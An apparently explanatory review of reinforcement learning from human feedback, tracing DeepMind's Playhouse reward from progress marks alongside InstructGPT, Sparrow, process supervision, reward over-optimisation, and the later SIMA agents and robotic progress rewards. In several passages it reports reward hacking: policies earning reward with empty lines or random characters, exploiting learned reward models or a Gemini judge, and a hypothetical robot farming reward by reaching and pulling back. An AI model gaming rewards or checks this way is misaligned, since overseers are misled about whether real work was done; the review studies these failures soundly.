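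In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues had also put imitation before human feedback in Atari games in 2018. In December 2020, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* added an explicit argument for this order, that a human judgment reveals little about an agent that almost always fails.

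The DeepMind team also had more reason to argue the point because, as its paper notes, the internet supplies large amounts of text for imitation, while recordings of people playing in a simulated house have to be made for the purpose.

Three chat assistants followed in 2022, before the Playhouse paper:

- In March, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.
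- In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an assistant built at Anthropic.
- In September, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection.

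The citations also suggest that the ideas moved from language models to the Playhouse. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to Christiano's work on robots and Atari games and to OpenAI's work on summaries. They cite Abramson and colleagues (2020), almost certainly the Playroom paper, only as an example of agents that follow instructions to navigate a simulated environment. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites all five language-model papers. One of these, the Sparrow paper, also came from DeepMind, but it shares no authors with the Playhouse paper.

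### The recipes side by side

| System | Imitation before feedback | What people judged | Penalty for leaving the initial policy | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Internet text, plus books for the style tasks | Best of four continuations | On the whole text | Yes, in some experiments |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Internet text, then human summaries | Better of two summaries | On the whole text | Yes, in large batches |
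| InstructGPT, 2022 | Internet text, then written demonstrations | Ranking of four to nine answers | On the whole text | Few data from later rounds |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Internet text, then its own behaviour under a prompt | Better of two replies | On the whole text, very weak | Roughly weekly |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Internet text, then approved dialogues | Best of several replies, and broken rules | On the whole text | Yes |
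| Playhouse, 2022 | Recordings of two people playing | Moments of progress and regress | Only on when to speak | Two, for towers |

All six groups built their reward model from a network already trained by imitation, so it could process language, or both pictures and language, before it was trained on any judgments. The groups chose the model's size in different ways. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters whether the policy had 1.3 billion or 175 billion, while the Playhouse team enlarged the agent and the reward model together and so could not tell which of them had produced the gains.

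An experiment by Bai and colleagues helps separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest one. If the same holds in the Playhouse, some of the benefit of larger networks there probably came from more reliable rewards.

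Sparrow's reward model also learned from false examples, much as the Playhouse model did. Glaese and colleagues added a randomly chosen reply from another conversation to each comparison to teach the model to penalise off-topic answers. The Playroom team had already used mismatched instructions for its evaluation model in 2020, although nothing in the Sparrow paper suggests that its team took the idea from there.

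**The penalty.** Stiennon and colleagues subtract a cost from the reward for each summary:

R = r − β ln(π / π₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy gives the summary, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave it. The penalty for a summary that has become 20 times as likely is 3.0β. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence between the two policies. The penalty keeps the summaries varied and close to those the reward model was trained on.

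Bai and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points, which by the Bradley-Terry formula moves an even choice to less than 52.5%. They suspected that they could have left the penalty out. The Playhouse team also used a weight of 0.001, but the two weights are not comparable because the Playhouse penalty covers a single decision at each step and the rewards have different scales.

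The Playhouse team could probably manage with such a narrow penalty because it kept training the agent to imitate people during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues did something partly similar with InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some public tests, such as reading comprehension and translation, so they mixed in updates that made ordinary internet text more probable. This greatly reduced the drop in scores and hardly changed how much people liked the answers. But internet text only keeps a model close to how people write in general, whereas the Playhouse recordings show people carrying out the same kinds of request that the agent is practising.

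Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting new judgments during training mattered for summaries but not for style. People preferred the summarising model trained with fresh judgments 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on judgments of the original model's output.

Bai and colleagues also ran a control that the Playhouse team's tower experiment lacked, in which they changed the quality of the data but not the amount. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and another on the same number drawn equally from early models, models that picked their best reply with a reward model, and models already trained by reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. Better data helped even without more data, which makes it more plausible that the second tower agent improved partly because its data were better.

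The group also used several versions of the assistant at once, because reinforcement learning makes a model's replies less varied. The second round of tower episodes came from a single agent.

The best-known result for a small language model trained with human feedback is that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is hard to compare with the Playhouse result, in which an agent with 71 million parameters beat a cloned agent with 165 million, because GPT-3 had learned only from internet text. InstructGPT's advantage therefore includes what it learned from written demonstrations.

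The summarization results are a closer match to the Playhouse work, because both models had learned from human examples. People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation alone. Among models with 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the advantage from feedback came from writing longer summaries.

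Neither group tested whether people's time would have been better spent on more demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues name this as a limitation, because they could not afford the comparison. Watching the marked Playhouse episodes would take 36,500 hours. If the team had paid people to play in pairs for the same number of person-hours, it would have gained about 219,000 five-minute episodes, an increase of nearly 80% over the data used to train MIA. The Playroom agents had improved steadily with each doubling of the data, so collecting more demonstrations is a serious alternative. An agent trained on the larger dataset would have been a fairer comparison for the BC+RL agent than a larger network trained on the existing recordings.

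### Two answers or two moments

The largest difference is in what people compared. A language model can easily answer the same text twice, and a person can read both answers and choose between them. This also works for long conversations. With Sparrow, raters chose among several replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one to the next comparison. The Playhouse paper uses this contrast to explain its choice of marks.

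Ranking several answers also yields more than one preference per reading, since four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model memorised its examples when they treated these pairs as independent, so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together. The Playhouse pseudocode likewise processes the pairs one episode at a time.

The two kinds of judgment lead to different rewards. Stiennon's model received one score at the end of each summary, without discounting. This works for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). A five-minute Playhouse episode has 1,125 steps, so a single score at the end would provide very little information about which steps led to it. The Playhouse agent therefore receives a reward whenever the utility changes, but the drawback is a horizon of only a few seconds.

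Chat assistants also have a limited horizon, since their reward stops at the end of a reply. Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a tax form and it asks which country they live in. The question becomes useful two replies later, but the assistant is rewarded for it only if the reward model scores the question itself as a good reply. The Playhouse team listed the difficulty of learning long-term preferences as a possible weakness of both its own work and the recent studies of dialogue.

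Raters who compare answers can indicate that one correct answer is clearer, kinder or more complete than another. Marks of progress leave out these differences, which may be what people care about most in a chat assistant. Marks suit tasks in which an agent can get closer to a goal, but it is unclear what a rater would mark as progress halfway through a poem.

The language groups also published more about the quality of their judgments. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward model predicted the choices of raters it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other raters with 69.6%. Such figures show how much room a reward model has to improve. The Playhouse paper reports neither how often raters agreed on marks nor how accurately the reward model predicted them.

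### Marks and the steps of a solution

In language-model research, the feedback most similar to the Playhouse marks is feedback on the individual steps of a mathematical solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), also from DeepMind, was published in the same month as the Playhouse paper. It compared two kinds of reward model on school-level word problems. One was trained only on whether the final answer was right, and the other on judgments from people who had looked for the first wrong step in each solution.

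Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but they differed in how often the reasoning contained mistakes. The best system reduced the rate of wrong final answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a reasoning mistake fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Achieving that drop required either step-level feedback or a reward model that behaved much like it.

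Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. The group had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the group also ran a smaller controlled comparison, in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Step-level feedback again did better. The group did not use its reward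 model for reinforcement learning.

Unlike a utility, a product of step probabilities can't rise again after a mistake. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. This is right for a proof, where a false step puts everything after it in doubt. In the Playhouse, a solver that drops a tissue roll can pick it up again, so the utility has to be able to rise again too.

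Steps in a math solution are also easier to compare with outcomes, because a program can check the final answer. The Playhouse paper has no equivalent experiment. The team could have trained one reward model on marks and another on a single verdict per request, then compared the agents. Uesato's results suggest that the two agents might have completed similar numbers of requests, and that the marks might mainly have reduced mistakes along the way, such as knocking things over. But Playhouse requests take far more steps than a school math problem, which should make verdicts alone less useful.

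### What over-optimisation implies for the Playhouse

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training summarising models with stronger and weaker KL penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation against the reward model, but with heavier optimisation their approval fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, people liked the summaries less the higher the reward model scored them.

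Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the pattern systematically. People's judgments are expensive, so the group let a large reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from these labels, and language models trained against the smaller ones. The large model then showed how good the results really were. For reinforcement learning, the group fitted the true score with

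true gain = d (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the penalty.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain reaches its peak of about 3.1 at d = 10. At d = 20 it is down to 2.0, and at d = 28 it is gone. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the decline and made it smaller. A KL penalty increased the reward that the small model predicted at a given distance but produced no measurable improvement in the true score.

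In this example, the policy at d = 20 is still much better than the one it started from, but stopping at d = 10 would have been better. The same may be true of the Playhouse BC+RL agent. Its 89% success rate shows that training had not erased its gains, but not that the agent was at its best when training stopped. Gao's curves come from short texts and a simulated rater, and the Playhouse agent continued behavioral cloning throughout training, so it may peak at a much greater distance or decline more gently.

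Bai and colleagues used a check that would have suited the Playhouse. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained the assistant against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Splitting the Playhouse's 364,690 marked episodes the same way would have left about 182,000 for each reward model and required no extra work from raters. As Bai's group acknowledges, the check can miss mistakes that both reward models share. In the Playhouse, both would have learned from raters who saw only the solver's view.

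### Rewards for language models since 2025

Researchers still use the 2019 method and run into its problems. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a small project in which the policy quickly learned to earn high rewards by writing empty lines, random characters and unfinished words. Rescaling the rewards made training stable but slow.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model as the policy moves away from the text that people judged. In its experiments, adjusting the strength of the KL penalty improved the results, but less than correcting the reward model did. Such corrections commonly give old examples more weight if the current policy would be likely to produce them. This would be difficult with Playhouse episodes, because if a new agent were just 1% more likely than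 the old one to take each of an episode's 1,125 recorded actions, the episode's weight would grow about 73,000-fold.

For mathematics and programming, developers now often train models without a learned reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used programs to compare final answers with known solutions and run tests on code. It avoided a neural reward model for this training because it expected the policy to exploit one. The first version, trained on these checks alone, reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final model, the company added an initial imitation stage and, later, rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

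The Playhouse agent trained on six programmed checks had a similar but more serious problem, because it did poorly with people overall. Solving thousands of different mathematics problems evidently teaches more general skills than carrying out six templated requests.

DeepSeek-AI also tried step-level rewards but abandoned them. It reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, that the correctness of intermediate steps was hard to judge, and that the policy learned to exploit the reward model. The Playhouse interface does not require predefined steps, because raters choose which moments to judge. It does not solve the other two problems, and it requires a great deal of human labour.

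## After 2022: vision-language models as judges, and SIMA

The Playhouse reward model took more than five million human marks to train, and the team could rely on it only for behaviour close to what raters had seen. From 2023, DeepMind researchers tried to reduce the need for human labelling by using vision-language models, which are trained on large amounts of internet text and images before they are used to judge agents. By the end of 2025, a model of this kind was setting practice tasks for the company's newest game-playing agent and grading its attempts.

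### Asking Flamingo whether the agent succeeded

Du and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, DeepMind's vision-language model. They gave it a short clip and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and it answered yes or no.

The Playhouse training data came from 546,887 recordings made between September 2021 and April 2022, some from the Standardised Test Suite and the rest of people playing. Raters had already judged each recording and marked the moment of success. The group used only requests that involve moving and handling things, not questions. It cut each recording into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and labelled a clip "yes" if the task was complete by its end. Training changed the parts of Flamingo that process images and kept the language layers fixed. To judge a whole episode, the group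 asked about each clip in turn and counted the episode as a success if any answer was yes.

The comparison model was the purpose-built one that processes 32 frames from the whole episode at once. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50% and people score about 88%.

| Test recordings | Purpose-built model | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out episodes like those in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
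| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Flamingo scored 50% on all three tests before this training, so it could not yet replace the raters. On familiar tasks, the trained version matched a model designed for the job. Both were far better at judging new agents than the 2020 evaluation model, which had learned only from human play.

In the second row, neither model lost accuracy when the agents were new, which is relevant to the Playhouse team's worry that judgments go out of date as agents change. However, the group was testing these models as evaluators, so the new agents had presumably never been trained against them. Training against a judge is a harder test because it rewards an agent for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

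For the third row, the group chose tasks that contained something missing from the training data. The training data included arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, for example, but the models now had to judge a square. Other tasks used a new verb, "hit", or a new object, a train engine. The purpose-built model did no better than guessing. The group attributes Flamingo's lead of about nine points to its earlier training on internet data, which included such words. Flamingo's balanced accuracy of 59.3% is still too low to be of much use, because about 41 in 100 of its verdicts would be wrong for an agent that succeeds half the time.

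Du and colleagues tested changed scenes only with a real robot arm, so they did not measure how well either model would work in an altered Playhouse. They also did not train a Playhouse agent on Flamingo's verdicts, because they wanted to study the effects of false approvals and false rejections first and because the larger model took a lot of compute to run during agent training. A yes-or-no verdict also contains less information than a utility. An average Playhouse instruction lasts between five and six clips, and a perfect judge would answer "no" to all but the last, even if the agent was making progress.

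Other researchers tried to do without human judgments altogether. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) takes the reward from a model that places pictures and sentences in the same space, with each picture close to sentences that describe it. The program measures how close the agent's current view is to the goal and to several descriptions of other things, turns these similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward if the goal's probability passes a threshold. The paper also mentions another use of Flamingo in the Playhouse, hindsight relabelling, in which the model writes a new instruction for an existing recording. If an agent picked up a book when the setter wanted a duck, its recording is still a good demonstration of "pick up the book", and another agent can learn from it by cloning.

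### SIMA: many games and no learned reward

In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that follows typed instructions in more than ten 3D environments. Seven are commercial games, including Goat Simulator 3 and the planet-exploration game No Man's Sky. The Playhouse is one of four research environments, now with better graphics and with activities such as cooking and painting.

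SIMA learned by behavioural cloning. Some of its data came from pairs of people watching the same screen, where a setter gave instructions and a solver carried them out. Other players played alone and wrote the instructions afterwards. As in MIA, the network chooses eight sets of actions at a time, but it processes images with two vision models pretrained on other images and video. The team focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to complete, roughly a quarter of the average in the Playhouse.

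Abi Raad and colleagues give practical reasons for relying on imitation. Each copy of a commercial game needs its own graphics processor, so they could not run the hundreds or thousands of copies that reinforcement learning often uses. The games also keep running while the agent computes its next action, and they give it no reward. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse as a person does, so it can learn directly from recordings of people.

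The Playhouse illustrates the scale of the first problem. A reinforcement learning run there would use about 28 years of play. With 8,000 simulated rooms running at once, as in 2020, that takes about 31 hours at normal speed. With 100 copies of a game, the same amount of play would take more than three months.

These reasons rule out large amounts of practice, but they do not fully explain why SIMA has no reward model, since people could also have marked progress in recorded games. The SIMA team does not discuss that option, and it cites the 2022 Playhouse paper for the network and the environment, not for the marks. The team does mention that commercial games are hard to reset to exactly the same state, which would have made setter-replay difficult.

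One trace of a judge remains inside SIMA, which also learned to predict whether it had reached its goal. To make the agent pay more attention to its instructions, the team used a formula in place of a reward:

π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ [π(image, language) − π(image)]

π stands for the raw scores the network gives to possible actions, before it turns them into probabilities. The network computes them once with the instruction and once without, and the formula exaggerates the difference. Suppose that grabbing a knife scores 1.0 without the instruction and 2.0 with it, while walking on scores 2.5 either way, so the agent favours walking on in both cases. With λ = 1, the score for the knife rises to 3.0, and the agent now favours the knife. This method noticeably improved performance in the three research environments where the team tested it. It cannot teach the agent anything new, because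 it only strengthens an effect that the instruction already has.

### Three ways of scoring SIMA

Even without a reward, the team needed to know whether SIMA had done what people asked. In the research environments, programs checked the state of the simulator, as in the scripted probe tasks, but more strictly. Many tasks included distractor objects, and an agent that touched one failed immediately, even if it would have later completed the task.

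Commercial games do not give researchers access to their internal state. For No Man's Sky and Valheim, a Viking survival game, the team therefore used software that reads the on-screen messages these games display when, for example, a player collects a resource. This method takes little effort and does not depend on a rater's opinion, but it cannot detect outcomes that trigger no message, such as making a pile of rocks to mark a spot.

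People judged the remaining tasks by watching videos. The judges had played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them rated each video. They marked an attempt as failed if it began with irrelevant actions, even if the agent then followed the instruction. Action log-probabilities, which had already misled the Playhouse team, again correlated at most weakly with performance.

The strict rules also affected people's scores. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, experienced players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34%, and a version of SIMA that received no instructions 11%. The judges did not know that some of the videos showed people. One player who was asked to recharge a mining tool failed after first opening the starship menu. SIMA did much worse than the experienced players, though a more lenient standard might have changed the margin.

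SIMA, which trained on many games, did 67% better on average than agents that each trained on a single environment. Broader data partly replaced the feedback used to improve agents in the Playhouse, although nobody has compared the two methods on the same agent.

### SIMA 2: Gemini as player, setter and judge

Google DeepMind announced its next agent, SIMA 2, on 13 November 2025, describing it as an interactive gaming companion. According to the technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, which the team trained further on recordings of people playing. It writes its key presses and mouse movements as text, and it can also answer the user or reason in writing before it acts.

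People still supplied most of this data, partly as setters and solvers. Players do not write down their thoughts, so Gemini Pro, a larger Gemini model, added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of recordings.

The team then used reinforcement learning, which it had not used for SIMA. Each practice task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result to determine the reward. Contractors explored the area around a random starting point and suggested tasks. The team found more by running its checking programs over recordings of human play to see where players had reached a goal. It kept only tasks that a person could finish in the time allowed. For question-answering tasks, people wrote the question and the answer for a screenshot.

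In 2022, the Playhouse agent that practised six tasks scored by programmed checks did badly with people. SIMA 2 practised a much wider range of tasks, in nine or ten environments, and started from a model that already understood ordinary language. Either difference could explain why this kind of training worked for SIMA 2, and the main text of its report does not show how much of the agent's skill came from reinforcement learning.

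On average, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced players, both on automatic tests and when five people rated each video. The team had made the tests harder. When on-screen text signals success, it now often has to stay up for several seconds, so an agent can no longer pass by triggering it briefly. The earlier tests shared this weakness with the Position task of 2020.

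Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to produce this skill. Without training on gameplay, the small version succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. The further training also made SIMA 2 score lower than the original model on other tests, by 8.4% on programming, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The team calls these losses minor, but the last two seem larger than that.

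### Practice without human raters

SIMA 2 comes closest to the Playhouse reward model in a separate experiment, in which the agent improved in a game it had never trained on. One Gemini model set the tasks and another judged the attempts. The task setter observed the running game, so it could set tasks that were possible there, and it could use the judge's scores to focus on weak skills. The 2022 setter was frozen and could not adapt in this way.

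The judge scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so directly, without unnecessary actions. Playhouse raters had similarly given negative marks for irrelevant actions.

Human judgments influenced Gemini's scores only through the wording of the rubric. People compared pairs of attempts at the same task, and the team adjusted the rubric until Gemini's scores agreed with these comparisons on a small set of recordings. Refining a page or so of instructions this way takes far fewer human preferences than training the Playhouse reward model, a network with 71 million parameters. The SIMA 2 team could compare whole episodes because many of its recordings began from a fixed game state with a fixed instruction. The Playhouse team had rejected such comparisons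 because no two of its episodes were alike.

The game was ASKA, another Viking survival game. The agent was tested on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first it reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice and training, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

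These scores came from the same Gemini judge that had supplied the reward, so they show only that the agent learned to satisfy the judge, possibly by exploiting a flaw in it. A second experiment is more convincing. After the agent had practised tasks from the Gemini setter, the team instructed it by hand. It built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further in the game than SIMA 2 had without the practice.

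The team repeated the method in scenes from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Gemini again gave the scores. The agent practised finding things in urban scenes and improved on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

### What remained of the 2022 method

The table compares the three agents. For SIMA 2, it separates the main training from the self-improvement experiment.

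| | Playhouse, 2022 | SIMA, 2024 | SIMA 2, main training | SIMA 2, self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Cloning of two-person play | Cloning, with ready-made vision models | Gemini, then human play | The trained SIMA 2 |
| Practice tasks | Mostly replayed human setters | None | Proposed by people or found in their recordings | Set by Gemini, or a fixed list |
| Reward | Change in learned utility | None | Programmed checks | Gemini's score for each attempt |
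| Use of human judgments | Reward and testing | Testing | Testing | Wording of the rubric |

The later work kept the setter and solver, the order of imitation first and reinforcement learning second, and the use of people to judge recordings as the final test. It dropped the reward for progress within an attempt, along with the marks that reward depended on. Gemini gives one score for a whole video, so an agent that picks up the right object and then drops it gets credit for picking it up only if the rubric and the judge allow for it.

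Nobody has published a comparison of vision-language models with reward models trained on human marks, so this change does not show that the marks were inferior. The work of collecting marks would be reason enough to switch, since a company with a dozen games would have to collect them on the scale of the Playhouse for each game. *SIMA 2* cites the 2020 Playroom paper but not the 2022 paper on marks, and the team does not say whether it tried using marks.

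### Judging moments again, in robotics

Robotics researchers have meanwhile returned to measuring progress within an attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* explains that a verdict at the end does not show whether a robot's current action helps, changes nothing or undoes earlier work. The same limitation applies to Gemini's single score. These researchers may not have taken the idea from the Playhouse, since Cabi's group had already ranked moments of a robot's episode in 2019.

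Nie and colleagues also address a limitation of the IBT model, whose utilities have no fixed scale. They first train a vision-language model on successful expert runs, using elapsed time as a label, so that scores are near 0 at the start of a task and near 1 at its end. They then train it on comparisons between moments of the same run, including failed runs, to correct it where elapsed time is a poor measure of progress. A score of 0.9 should therefore mean much the same in any run.

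In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a vision-language model compares two pictures taken at different times and returns +1, −1 or 0, which correspond closely to a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark. The pictures appear in random order during training, so the model cannot succeed by always preferring the later one. It must also describe the physical difference between them before answering.

Used alone, however, such a reward could be exploited. Suppose the model compares pictures one second apart. A robot that takes ten seconds to reach for a cup could collect +10, then lose only 2 by pulling back in two seconds. It could repeat this for a net gain of 8 each time, much like the cyclist that rode in circles. Rewarding changes in utility, as the Playhouse team did, largely prevents this. The same paper describes two other models, one that estimates progress between 0 and 1 and one that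 judges completion, and either would make this behavior easier to detect.

*Robometer* (2026) trains a model to estimate progress at each frame and to choose between two whole runs. Like the IBT model, it estimates progress from the instruction and the frames so far. It must output zero if the robot is doing a different task. Choosing between runs lets it learn from failures without anyone marking where they went wrong.

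These robot models judge attempts at one stated task, whereas a Playhouse setter could change the request partway through a recording.
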